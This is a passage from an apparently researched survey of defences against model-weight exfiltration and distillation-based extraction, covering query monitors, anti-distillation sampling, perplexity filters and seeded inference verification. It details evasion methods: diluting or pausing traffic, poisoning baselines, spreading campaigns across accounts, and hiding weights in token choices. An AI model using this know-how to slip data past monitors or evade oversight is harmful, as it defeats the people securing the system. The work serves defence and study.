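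*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* explains how this fits with the square-root law. If the hider imitates normal data perfectly, the amount they can hide grows in proportion to the traffic. In practice neither side knows normal data perfectly, so the authors doubt that anyone will ever hide information with perfect security in material as complex as digital media. When the imitation is imperfect, the watcher can again accumulate evidence.

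This is less reassuring for language models, because a model can generate any number of samples of its own normal answers, from any starting point. An intruder who controls a model server therefore has something close to the perfect sampler that a human correspondent lacks. If the intruder hides data in the choice among equally normal answers, without making the answers longer or more frequent than usual, counting outgoing bytes won't reveal it. Re-running the model on a trusted machine, as Rinberg and colleagues do, can help because it leaves the intruder far fewer acceptable answers to choose from.

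For extraction, the nearest equivalent is an operator who passes on questions from real users. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, points out that these questions may have the same distribution as everyone else's, in which case no monitor that sees only the questions can separate them. Khilar also proves a version of the limit for campaigns that only some honest users resemble. Suppose a group of honest accounts that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks, and the company accepts false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks. A detector that catches the campaign with probability q also flags the honest group with probability q, so q can be at most α/π. If lookalikes appear in 5% of weeks and the company accepts false alarms in 1%, it can catch the campaign at most 20% of the time. Better statistics cannot raise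 that limit, so to catch more, the company has to find another feature on which thieves and honest customers differ.

### A cryptographic limit on watching queries

Canetti and Karchmer (2021) showed in *Covert Learning* that a thief who copies the behaviour of ordinary users can sometimes keep the advantage of choosing the questions. Their motivating example is a biologist who has to run every experiment in public but wants to be the only person who learns from them. They devised ways to choose questions so that an observer who sees every question and answer learns no more than some random examples would reveal. These methods work for two simple kinds of model, noisy parity functions and decision trees.

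Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, turned this into a limit on defences that look for thieves by analysing the distribution of a customer's queries. Karchmer calls such a defence complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches extractors and prevents them from copying the model. An efficient defence that meets even a basic form of completeness cannot be sound for any model that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute, meaning a tree whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

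The theorem depends on an unproved assumption about Learning Parity with Noise, the problem of finding a secret string of d bits. The solver receives random strings, each with an extra bit that records whether the number of positions where both the string and the secret have a 1 is odd or even. A fixed proportion of these extra bits are wrong. Simple algebra would recover the secret if there were no errors, but cryptographers believe that the errors make the problem hard. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it with constant probability. Karchmer needs a stronger, "subexponential" form of the assumption, in which algorithms that run considerably longer also fail.

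Karchmer's result rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't mean a particular detector will miss a particular campaign against a language model. Decision trees are far simpler than chatbots, and real customers' questions look nothing like random strings of bits. An extraction method that runs in polynomial time can also need a very large number of queries, so a company might still notice the volume even when the content doesn't reveal the attack. The theorem doesn't cover defences that also use payment details or network addresses.

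### An attacker who knows the false-alarm setting

Many attackers can't imitate normal traffic closely, but they can choose how far to depart from it. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studied this choice for CUSUM. Their attacker knows γ, the detector's average run length before a false alarm, and uses it to pick a constant shift. They assume the defender has tuned the detector to exactly that shift. Even so, if the shift is small enough, the average detection delay grows in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm. The detector is then of little use, because it takes about as long to detect the attack as to raise a false alarm.

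But an attacker this cautious takes very little each day. Ramtin and colleagues measure harm as the size of the shift multiplied by the delay before the alarm, and find that an attacker can do harm of at most the order of √γ in that time. The square-root law thus also applies when the defender doesn't know when the attack begins.

Reducing false alarms therefore increases the possible harm more when the attacker adapts to the detector's setting than when the attack is fixed. Going from one false alarm every 1,000 days to one every million days raises the greatest possible harm by a factor of about 32 (the square root of 1,000) if the attacker adapts, but only doubles it if the attack is fixed. This mainly affects alarms for customer accounts, which must each go a long time between false alarms because there are so many accounts.

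False alarms have some value against an attacker who knows the detector. An alarm that goes off by chance during a theft works like a random inspection, and it can end the theft if staff investigate thoroughly. This protection disappears if staff have learned to dismiss alarms, as Axelsson feared.

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) extended the analysis to separate measurements, such as daily counts, in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. They proved that the finer approximation, which gave a delay of 240 days in the earlier example, becomes exact as the run length grows and the attack shrinks. They also considered other measures of harm. If the harm per day is proportional to the relative entropy raised to a power ρ between 0 and 1, the greatest possible harm is of the order of γ^(1 − ρ).

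For a leak that simply adds to the average traffic, ρ is one half, which gives the square root. A smaller ρ means the attacker can do much harm with little statistical trace. An extractor may have a small ρ, because a question's usefulness for training need not have much to do with how unusual it looks. The maximum harm then grows almost in proportion to γ, and a rate-based detector limits it much less.

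### Pauses and shifting baselines

Ramtin and colleagues' attacker keeps to one rate, but real attackers can stop and start. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018), which concerns attacks on electricity networks, describes how an attacker who knows the normal and attacked distributions can delay detection by CUSUM. The attacker switches the attack on and off, which keeps the running total lower on average. The paper also offers countermeasures. Similar attacks work against all detectors based on CUSUM, according to the paper.

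Pausing slows a thief who has to move data, and a total over a whole month still includes all the bytes sent, however the thief spaces them out. A defender can therefore run a long fixed-window total alongside CUSUM. The total is weaker than CUSUM at detecting a steady leak, but pauses don't reset it.

Baseline poisoning is harder to counter because both the square-root law and the analysis of CUSUM assume that the defender knows what normal traffic looks like. By undermining that knowledge, the attacker creates the uncertainty that makes it possible to hide traffic at a steady rate. Khilar found that a slow build-up during the calibration weeks sharply reduced detection in chat traffic.

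A baseline built on medians is harder to poison than one built on means, because a few contaminated days can't move a median far. That protects against short bursts of poisoning, but a slow attack can eventually contaminate most of the record. A defender can also keep an old baseline from a trusted period and compare each new one with it. This catches large shifts that build up through many small updates, but it also flags legitimate growth.

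It helps to measure something that growth affects less, such as the difference between the bytes that leave a server and the bytes in the answers that customers requested. If demand doubles, both counts double and the difference stays small. An intruder could still pass this check by sending the data out inside requested answers, but the fake customer accounts would then have to request a large volume of answers, which the company could also look for.

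### Tests on slow data theft

Most research on unusual network traffic has focused on events faster than a patient theft. *Malicious Overtones* (Powell, 2019) reviews methods designed to detect sudden floods of traffic, outages and the spread of computer worms. One looks for events lasting three to four hours, and another for events of no more than five minutes. A widely used set of test data from 1999 contains no data theft. A detector can therefore have excellent published results and still not help a company detect a theft that takes weeks.

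Powell built a detector for thefts that last days or weeks. It uses only the number of bytes a machine sends and receives over time, so encryption doesn't affect it. For each outside system the machine communicates with, the detector converts the traffic record into frequencies, so a long record takes no more numbers to describe than a short one. Without needing examples of theft, several classifiers learn what is normal for that machine from the balance between incoming and outgoing bytes, regular rhythms, short irregularities and how densely the traffic fills the period.

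Powell tested the detector on three kinds of machine, using simulated thefts that moved constant or varying amounts of data at regular or irregular intervals. Its false positive rate was below 2%. On an office workstation, it generally caught thefts unless they combined mostly incoming traffic, few connections and a short duration, which would make it hard to move much data. On an email gateway, it did moderately well on some kinds of theft. It did poorly on a public web server, because the server's ordinary traffic had timing patterns like those of many thefts.

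A server that handles customers' queries to an AI model is much more like the web server than the workstation, because it sends data to many outside systems all day, at times that customers decide. If it had 10,000 connections a day, even a 1% false-positive rate would give staff 100 false alarms daily. Powell's results are more encouraging for the internal machines where a company stores its weights, which have little reason to send data outside.

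Powell also describes an earlier study by Marchetti and colleagues, who ranked all the machines in an organisation by how suspicious their traffic was, based on the number of bytes sent, connections made and outside addresses contacted. The ranking reliably detected thefts of more than 500 Mb a day. That is very little compared with a file of several terabytes, but the figure comes from an ordinary organisation's network. On a service that sends out hundreds of gigabytes a day, the same amount would be a tiny part of normal variation.

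### A fixed total before a deadline

A thief who wants a model's weights needs nearly the whole file, if Brown and colleagues are right about partial copies, and needs it before the model is out of date, whereas someone hiding messages can settle for whatever amount is safe to send. Under the square-root law, the time needed to move data unnoticed grows as the square of the amount. Doubling the file's size therefore quadruples the time, and compressing the file to half its size cuts the time to a quarter.

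The defender only has to make theft take longer than the model's useful life. This is much easier than the goals in the theorems. The theorems describe what happens as the watching time grows without limit, so they give little idea of how long theft would actually take. A radio watcher can collect millions of readings in a short time, while a company that counts outgoing data once a day gets 365 a year. Counting every minute increases the evidence by less than it increases the number of readings, because traffic in one minute closely resembles traffic in the next. In 2017, *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* observed that researchers had not studied the effect of a limited number of readings well, even for radio.

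The thief can also spread the theft over many servers. If the defender judges each server separately, the amount that can leave unnoticed grows in proportion to the number of servers. If the defender pools the evidence and the servers vary independently, it grows only as the square root of that number, as with Ker's pictures. Servers that share customers don't vary independently, because a busy day raises traffic on all of them. The defender can subtract this shared variation first, but will then miss a thief who raises traffic equally on every server.

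Extraction has no such fixed total, and an operator who loses one account can continue with the others, whereas the sender in Bash and colleagues' theorem must avoid any detection. The square-root law still limits how far a campaign can depart from ordinary use. In Khilar's data on chat traffic, about 1.5% of ordinary questions were of the kind a thief would want. At 1,640 questions a week for twelve weeks, ordinary users would have asked about 290 such questions. Khilar calculates that an extractor sending the same total number of questions could include only about 51 more of that kind before the best test would be expected to detect the extraction.

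That bound assumes that the company already knows which accounts to watch. It is also tight only because few ordinary users ask what the thief wants to know. On a service where most customers ask coding questions, a thief who wants to copy a model's coding ability can ask almost only coding questions and still resemble them.

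## Experiments with detectors that watch queries for model extraction

The theorems concern the best possible detector and the most careful attacker. Real detectors and attackers fall short of these ideals, so only experiments can show how well one catches the other. In the early experiments, the detectors protected image classifiers and analyzed each customer account separately.

### Judging each account separately

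*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for thieves who have few images of their own and make more by altering them. For each image an account submits, the detector measures the distance to the nearest earlier image that the model put in the same class. An honest customer's distances roughly follow a normal distribution, but a thief who alters images in fixed-size steps produces too many distances of the same length. Once the detector has about 100 distances, it tests how well they fit a normal distribution and raises an alarm if the fit is poor.

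PRADA caught two attacks on a model that reads handwritten digits within 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560, without false alarms. On a traffic-sign model, a setting strict enough to catch every attack also flagged honest customers who sent a series of photographs of the same sign, as an approaching car would.

An attacker who knows how the detector works can restore the normal curve by adding useless queries. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes at least three to ten of them for every useful query. They also conceded that an attacker with enough accounts can avoid detection. An attacker who has real photographs from elsewhere may need neither method, since Mei and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, found PRADA insensitive to such attacks.

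*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes VarDetect, a detector that keeps each user's last 100 queries and compares their distribution with that of the model's own training images. Blocking the users it flagged cut the accuracy of a copied traffic-sign model from 94% to 7% when the attacker used unrelated photographs. It was much less effective when the attacker used altered images, and a copied clothing classifier still reached 76%, compared with 85% when there was no defence.

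Pal and colleagues also tested VarDetect against attackers who dilute their malicious queries with ordinary ones. On the clothing classifier, it caught attackers when 15% of their queries were malicious but missed them at 5%.

SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in the same year, looks for suspiciously similar pairs of images among an account's queries. According to Khilar, an attacker who adapts to SEAT needs 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. That makes extraction much harder for someone with ten accounts, but a large network already has many.

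All three detectors analyze each account's history separately, so they can detect little of a campaign divided among thousands of accounts. Pal and colleagues explicitly assume that each user has only one account.

The older detectors also do badly on text. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) ran PRADA and SEAT on questions to language models. PRADA flagged 52% of honest users and 49% of attackers, while SEAT flagged 14% of honest users and 15% of attackers. Neither detector distinguished the two groups, even though each attacker used a single account.

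### Testing a window of traffic

Liu and colleagues proposed to test a whole window of traffic, which can contain questions from many accounts. A standard language tool turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then compares the window with a baseline of honest questions by computing

discrepancy = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the baseline) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

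If the window and the baseline come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the discrepancy is close to zero. Statisticians call its square root the maximum mean discrepancy, which VarDetect also uses. The defender sets the threshold by computing the discrepancy between many pairs of honest samples, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen combinations of attack questions and honest questions, using windows of 1,500 questions. It flagged 0.3% of honest windows and every window that contained only attack questions. It caught 93.7% of windows when a tenth of the questions came from the attacker, and 59.0% when a twentieth did.

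Larger windows make the alarm far more likely to go off during an attack, as the theory of pooled evidence predicts. On five of the combinations, when 5% of the questions came from the attacker, the alarm went off 1.2% of the time with windows of 100 questions and 74.4% with windows of 1,500.

Attackers who chose questions closer to honest traffic were detected less often, but their copies were less accurate. In a test on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, detection at the 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, and the copy's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. Guessing gets about half of such reviews right, so the copy lost around a third of its advantage over guessing.

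The method can raise many false alarms and miss attacks if attack questions get into the baseline. When they made up 5% of the baseline, honest windows no longer matched it, and 63% of them set off the alarm. Windows with 5% attack traffic matched it almost perfectly, and only 0.3% of them set off the alarm.

The low false-alarm rate is also partly due to the test's design. The honest windows were random samples from the same collections as the baseline, whereas real customers change what they ask from week to week. Khilar ran a version of the same test on real chat traffic, with a threshold meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate, and the actual rate was 11.6%.

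### A monitor that compares accounts with one another

Khilar's study is the most thorough test so far of whether a company can find a network of accounts from their queries alone. In its scenario, the company has already tried and failed to link the accounts through payment details and network addresses.

Khilar used real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and treated each internet address as one account. Khilar developed the detectors on about a million messages, using 24 weeks for testing. Repeated tuning on the same weeks makes results look too good, so Khilar then froze the detectors and ran them once on 17 later weeks that had not been used to design them. Khilar also recorded predictions before each experiment and published the outcomes, including the 74 of 184 predictions that failed.

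Khilar inserted campaigns into this traffic, each with 50 accounts that together asked roughly 1,640 questions a week. Each account asked about as many questions as a typical user, so none stood out by volume. Most of the campaigns took their questions from public training datasets, such as MetaMathQA, a large set of generated maths problems.

The monitor first describes each account *a* by a list of numbers, yₐ, which records how its topics differ from those of all traffic in the previous four weeks. This prevents a topic from counting as suspicious merely because it is always popular. After removing the shift that all accounts share that week, the monitor compares each pair of accounts:

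r(a, b) = (yₐ · y_b) / (|yₐ| |y_b|).

The result, r(a, b), is 1 if accounts a and b differ from normal traffic in the same direction, and about 0 if their differences are unrelated. The monitor then chooses a weight v for each account to maximize the sum of vₐ v_b r(a, b) over all pairs of different accounts, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Accounts that differ from normal traffic in similar directions get large weights. The suspect group is the smallest set of accounts that carries half of the total weight.

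The monitor scores this group by how much its questions concentrate on a broad topic, relative to how often they nearly repeat one another. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds the 99th percentile of past weeks' scores.

Dividing by the lengths |yₐ| and |y_b| turned out to be the important step. An earlier version used how far each account differed from normal as well as in which direction, so one customer who asked only about chemistry homework could dominate the result. A campaign could also hide from that version by mixing ordinary questions into every account, which shortens yₐ but leaves its direction much the same.

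### Coordination among ordinary users

A monitor that searches for the most coordinated group of accounts will find one every week, even when no one is stealing a model. Many students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send near-identical questions from several accounts. To keep false alarms to 1% of weeks, the threshold has to be above the highest score of any honest group in 99% of weeks. Khilar calls this level the benign-coordination barrier, and the monitor can detect a campaign only if it scores above it. The barrier depends only on honest traffic, so a company can measure it without having seen an attack.

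In a simulation of 100 accounts querying an image classifier, detectors caught every campaign of 10,000 queries when there was no tightly clustered honest group. Adding one such group per window was enough to hide these campaigns.

The amount of coordination also changes over time. Khilar compared the strongest pattern of accounts moving together in real weeks with the strongest pattern after shuffling the questions between accounts. The real pattern was 1.14 times as strong in the development weeks, barely more than chance, and 2.22 times as strong in the later weeks, so a company that measured its barrier once would have been wrong a few months later.

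For the same reason, thresholds become unreliable over time. Thresholds that Khilar set on early weeks to give 1% false alarms gave 12% in later weeks. The textbook remedy of building artificial weeks of honest traffic from randomly drawn accounts also failed, because random draws break up the groups that cause the false alarms. Khilar had to use whole past weeks instead.

### What the monitor caught

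Detectors that judged accounts one at a time caught the campaigns in at most 1% of cases on the development weeks. These detectors were Khilar's own tests, not PRADA, VarDetect or SEAT, but the result is expected when every account behaves almost normally.

Group detectors did far better. The table gives Khilar's results for three of them on the 17 later weeks. One uses the size and direction of each account's difference from normal traffic, and another uses only the direction. The third, a broader version of the direction detector, examines up to 20 suspect groups and keeps the highest score.

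| Traffic | Size and direction | Direction only | Direction only, up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Plain maths campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Maths campaign, half ordinary questions | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' questions with extra maths | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Maths campaign after a slow rise | 2% | 32% | 0% |
| Honest benchmarking from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |

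The direction detector is the best of the three, because only it still caught diluted campaigns. Its detection rate for them varied from 50% to 96%, depending on the campaign, the language tool and how many accounts Khilar included. The false-alarm rate was about twice the intended 1%, but this estimate is based on few events, since false alarms occurred in only two or three of the 17 weeks.

When the size-and-direction detector fired in the development weeks, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. The flagged accounts are enough to start an investigation. Starting from 30% of the campaign's accounts, which a company would have to link by other means, the comparison of directions recovered nearly all of the rest, at least when Khilar gave the detector the campaign's size.

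The detectors respond to groups that share an unusual topic, which can happen for reasons other than extraction. Khilar designed the group score on the assumption that generated training questions avoid repetition, but the experiments contradicted this. In the development weeks, campaigns using maths questions written by people set off the alarm more often than campaigns using generated ones.

Honest customers who used ten accounts to test the model on a set of school maths problems set off the alarm about as often as thieves did. Many customers of AI companies run such tests, so an alarm is only a reason for a person to look more closely.

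### A slow rise in activity

Khilar also tested baseline poisoning, with a campaign that built up gradually during the weeks the detectors used for calibration. The direction detector's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the other two detectors' rates fell almost to zero.

A long history gives little protection, because the detector sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of past scores. Once more than 1% of the past windows contain the campaign, the campaign's own scores determine the threshold.

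On the development weeks, the slow rise cut the size-and-direction detector's detection rate from 95% to 12%. Using a baseline frozen during an early, trusted period raised it to 44%, but with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. Khilar considers this kind of poisoning the most serious threat to every detector in the study and leaves a proper defence to future work.

### Small networks among many customers

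The campaigns in these tests were large compared with the honest traffic. The 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of all accounts in a window. At a company with 100,000 active accounts, they would make up 0.05%.

Khilar therefore tried larger populations, and the detectors failed well before the populations reached realistic sizes. When the campaign's accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total, no detector combined an acceptable false-alarm rate with a useful chance of catching the campaign. Splitting the customers into small groups and testing each separately didn't help either. With one campaign account in each group, every detector failed in all 352 tests.

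This happened because the size-and-direction detector picked out the wrong accounts. When Khilar gave this detector the list of campaign accounts, their score was above the threshold at every population size, so the data contained enough evidence to detect them. The barrier implies that larger populations need a higher threshold because they contain more distinctive honest groups, but this detector's threshold stayed about the same from 250 accounts to 10,000.

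Khilar found nearly all undiluted campaigns among as many as 10,000 accounts by examining up to 20 suspect groups, but only with a threshold chosen by looking at the test data, which a company could not do. With thresholds a company could have set in advance, the lowest false-alarm rate was 5%. Khilar also had to build these large populations by pooling accounts from different weeks, which removes much of the coordination that honest users show within a single week. Campaigns may therefore be harder to detect in real populations of that size.

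Khilar also excluded accounts with fewer than ten questions a week from the main tests. A patient network with many accounts could keep most of them below that threshold. The detectors' good results therefore apply to moderately active accounts in a small population, and the study gives no evidence that they would hold at a large AI company. Consumer chats may also differ from the traffic of business customers, who send many questions through software and probably coordinate more.

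### What the undetected campaigns learned

Evading detection does little for an attacker if the collected data doesn't improve a model. To measure the improvement, Khilar trained a small model with 360 million parameters on the questions and answers each campaign would have collected. Before this training, the model solved 3.5% of the problems in a test of school maths. Training on 3,000 questions from the plain maths campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. Diluting the campaign by half reduced the gain to 7.6 points, about what half as many maths questions would have produced.

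Campaigns that escaped every detector gained much less than the plain campaign. One that used real users' questions with a higher share of maths gained 2.2 points. The most successful used problems rewritten to sound like real users' questions and gained 4.4 points, 42% as much as the plain campaign.

This comparison keeps the number of questions fixed, but a patient thief can ask more. More time would have helped these campaigns only if they could have found more suitable questions. The rewritten set amounted to only about 151 distinct problems after Khilar matched it to real traffic. In the campaign with real questions, the new maths questions ran out and earlier ones were repeated, and 10,000 questions worked no better than 3,000. But the model that did the rewriting was small, and a frontier model would probably write far more convincing questions. A thief who resells access to the model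 and passes on customers' requests has no shortage of suitable questions.

The 42% figure also rests on little data. The test had 400 problems, so 4.4 points is about 18 problems. Khilar used two training runs, and the answers came from existing datasets rather than a live model.

The choice of student matters even more. A slightly larger model that already had some mathematical skill gained 9.8 points from 100 questions and no more from 900, and diluting the questions did not reduce its gain. Khilar's explanation is that this model only needed to learn the format of the answers. A rival company whose own model is nearly as good might likewise need few answers, so avoiding detection would hinder it little. Evasion is a large handicap when the student lacks the skill it is trying to copy.

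An extractor can gain a good deal before even a quick alarm. At 1,640 questions a week, the small model had gained 8.8 points by the end of the first week, when the detectors usually caught the plain campaign. It would have taken about six weeks to gain 15.9. False alarms also accumulate when a detector can raise one every week, and about a quarter of the runs without any campaign had one within 16 weeks. A version of the size-and-direction detector that keeps the chance of *ever* giving a false alarm at 1%, as an e-process does, needed three weeks to catch the plain campaign, and by then the small model had gained 12.7 points. Khilar didn't measure how long the direction detector would take under the same guarantee.

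### Slowing suspects at random

A company can also act on suspicious accounts and watch what happens. Khilar proposes to slow down a suspect group in randomly chosen weeks and to check whether other accounts take over its work. The company fixes in advance which other accounts to watch and how to measure the takeover. It then calculates

p = (number of possible schedules that would show at least as large a takeover) / (number of possible schedules).

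Twelve weeks, each slow or normal, allow 4,094 possible schedules, excluding the two in which every week is the same. If the other accounts don't respond to the slowdown, the real schedule is no more likely than any other to line up with their activity, so a p-value below 1% occurs at most 1% of the time. This holds however much honest traffic drifts, and a thief cannot poison the test, because the company draws the schedule itself.

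In simulations, the test gave one false alarm in 120 runs and caught every campaign that moved its work to other accounts during the slowdown. Campaigns that didn't move their work lost 40% of their output. However, the test also flagged honest teams in 82% to 98% of runs when they shared a queue of work and switched away from slow accounts. Khilar estimates that the company would slow down 16 to 42 innocent accounts for each campaign it found. The test also takes twelve weeks, and extraction continues in the weeks without a slowdown. It seems most useful for confirming a suspicion about a long-running network.

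### Wasting the thief's questions

Some defences try to make the collected answers less useful. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) built decoys from 1,500 facts per subject that are true but nearly useless for the task a thief wants to copy, such as obsolete medical classifications. When a session looks like extraction, the system adds a short remark to its answers mentioning one of the decoy topics. Many extraction programs choose their next question from names in the last answer, so they follow the remark to the decoys, and each answer there leads to more decoys.

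Averaged over five tests in medicine, finance and law, the decoys reduced the copy's agreement with the original from 44.0% to 37.8%. This drop is modest given how many questions the decoys drew. In one medical test they drew about three quarters of the thief's questions, yet agreement fell by only eight points. The copy was trained from a capable eight-billion-parameter model that had probably already learned much of the material.

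The trap still depends on a detector, which scores each session by the length of the questions, words such as "define" and "explain", and the number of questions so far. None of 8,242 honest test questions triggered it. But the detector resets with each session. When the attacker split the same 500 questions over 20 sessions, the trap reduced agreement by only 1.1 points (standard deviation 1.4), compared with 8.2 before. Dai and Dong suggest adding up the scores across sessions and accounts, which would bring back the problem of linking them. The decoys also had almost no effect on thieves who worked through a fixed list of questions.

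### Making pooled answers less useful

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) describes another defense that doesn't require identifying the thief. The defense alters the model's choice of words so that its answers are less useful for training another model. The provider can adjust the strength of this effect, but strengthening it makes the model less accurate, and every customer gets the altered answers.

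Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, found a way to avoid that drawback for customers with a single account. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get many different answers. Normally the random numbers for each answer are independent. Under the new method, the provider groups questions by meaning and derives the random numbers from the question's group and how many questions in that group the account has already asked.

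Each account still gets answers with the usual quality and variety, because its count goes up with every question. But two accounts that each ask their fifth question from the same group get the same random numbers, and if their questions are also the same, they get the same answers. A thief who pools answers from many accounts therefore collects many near-copies.

In the simplest version, where all requests are alike, K accounts that ask T questions each get only T different answers in total instead of KT, so the student learns no more from a hundred accounts than from one. The guaranteed limit on the student's error from limited data then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With N groups of questions, the effective number of answers is about NT, so the defence is strongest against campaigns that use many accounts to copy a narrow skill.

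In tests with language models, Diao and colleagues assumed that the provider would link similar questions correctly 70% of the time. On school maths problems, one student model's gain fell from 29.8 points to 19.1 and another's from 49.5 to 36.4. Across all their language tests, student models kept 56% to 81% of the normal gain. An experiment with image models suggests that the method is sensitive to how well the linking works. A standard measure of error in the student model's images rose from 8.5 to 29.8 with full linking, but only to 9.2 with linking at 70% strength and 70% accuracy.

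The language tests suited the defence, because the attacker asked ten versions of each question. The defence would be less effective against an attacker who asked about many different subjects or worked out how the provider groups questions. Honest researchers who evaluate a model from many accounts would also get less varied answers, and Diao and colleagues recommend giving them a separate form of access.

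Slow extraction through a single account still works, since the answers within one account remain independent. The method removes much of the benefit of adding accounts, so a thief has to either ask more questions from each account, which per-account detectors can flag, or take longer to collect answers.

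## Experiments with detectors that check a model server's outputs for leaked weights

An intruder on a model server can hide the weights in ordinary answers without sending any extra bytes, so researchers have designed detectors that examine the answers themselves.

### Hiding data in ordinary answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. Often several tokens would read equally well. An intruder who controls the random choice can instead pick tokens that encode the stolen data, and an accomplice who receives the answer as a customer can recover the data from them.

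The intruder is limited only by how much freedom there is in choosing each token. Rinberg and colleagues point out that even choosing between the two most likely tokens encodes one bit per token and still produces natural text.

### Filtering out unlikely text

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed an early check of this kind. A small language model would score all outgoing data by its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is. If the small model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

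exp[ −(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n ].

A text in which every token had a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Model weights written directly as tokens would look random, and random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 have a perplexity of around 100,000 or more, so the filter could easily block them. The filter takes little compute, and it could run after answers are sent so that customers don't have to wait. It could also tolerate many false alarms. Karvonen calculated that if a company let through 100 megabytes of flagged data each day, a thief would still need 20,000 days to move a two-terabyte model that way.

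But an attacker can hide data in the choice between likely tokens without raising the perplexity much. Commenters on the proposal objected that an attacker who controls the server can use any choice of wording that natural language allows. They preferred that the company compress all outgoing text and put a hard limit on the compressed size, which could work because a small model can compress text that it can predict. A reply argued that the filter would still reduce how much data fits into each word, and that it is suited to defending against attackers who control only some of the machines.

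A later experiment in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) supports the objection. It used cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, to detect servers that secretly run a cheaper, degraded version of a model. When the researchers adjusted one sampling setting so that the degraded model's average cross-entropy matched the normal model's, detection fell almost to chance. The experiment concerned dishonest service providers, not theft, but the same weakness applies to detecting theft because many different texts have the same average perplexity, and an attacker can choose among them.

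### Re-running the model with the same seed

Inference verification leaves the attacker far less choice over which tokens to send. A computer's random numbers come from a seed, a starting number that determines all the others. If the company records the seed for each answer, it can work out which tokens the server should have sent.

Many servers use a method called Gumbel-Max sampling. For each token i, the server computes

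zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, gᵢ is a random number derived from the seed, and T is a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The server sends the token with the highest z. Over many seeds, this picks tokens with exactly the intended probabilities, but any single seed allows only one token at each position.

In Rinberg and colleagues' design, a tamper-evident log records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted machine runs its own copy of the model on a random sample of these records. It processes the prompt and the whole answer in one pass, which gives the scores for every position. It then regenerates the random numbers from the seed, computes the expected token at each position and compares it with the one the server sent. Processing a finished answer this way is typically three to ten times as fast as generating one. A mismatch at one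 position also doesn't affect later comparisons, because the machine computes each expected token using the text the server actually sent before it.

The machine can check a random sample of answers, provided the attacker can't predict which ones it will check. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of about 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The required sample size doesn't grow with total traffic, so checking stays practical on a busy service, but it does grow if the attacker hides data in a smaller share of the answers.

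### Harmless mismatches

If both machines calculated identically, a single unexpected token would prove that the server had a bug or an intruder. In practice, their results differ slightly because computers round off sums. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order depends on the type of chip and on how many requests the server is processing together. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, explains that a provider could remove this noise by no longer grouping requests flexibly, but this would make the service much slower. Rewriting the low-level software also works, but it adds a fixed overhead to the running time.

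Such small differences change the chosen token only when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose the model's scores for "big" and "large" are 3.00 and 2.50, and the seed adds 0.20 and 0.69. The totals are 3.20 and 3.19, so a rounding difference could make the server choose "large". If the seed adds 0.20 and −0.50 instead, the totals are 3.20 and 2.00, and rounding is very unlikely to explain why a server sent "large".

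Karvonen and colleagues turned this reasoning into a score called Token-DiFR:

δ = z(expected token) − z(sent token).

The score is zero when the tokens match, small when they differ but were nearly tied, and large when the server sent a token that rounding is unlikely to explain. The defender caps extreme scores so that a few outliers don't dominate, then averages the scores over many tokens.

The researchers tested the score on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched, and the rest usually had only two or three candidates. On the two smaller models, a server that used the wrong seed was detectable after 100 to 500 tokens. Detecting subtler faults took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because a slightly faulty server still sends the expected token more than 95% of the time.

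The check works best when the trusted machine closely resembles the server. When the researchers treated several chip types as normal, the average score no longer detected the smallest faults on the 30-billion-parameter model. Neither they nor Rinberg and colleagues tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service by having a small model draft text for the large one to check.

Karvonen and colleagues also compared compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, and needed only two tokens to detect a heavily compressed model. But a fingerprint shows only that the model processed a text, and the server can compute a valid fingerprint for any text. Fingerprints would therefore miss data hidden in the choice of tokens.

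### A limit on how much can leak

Rinberg and colleagues asked how much data even a very capable attacker could get past a check on the server's outputs. They describe theft as a game in which an attacker on the server sends a message to an accomplice outside while a warden inspects the model's answers.

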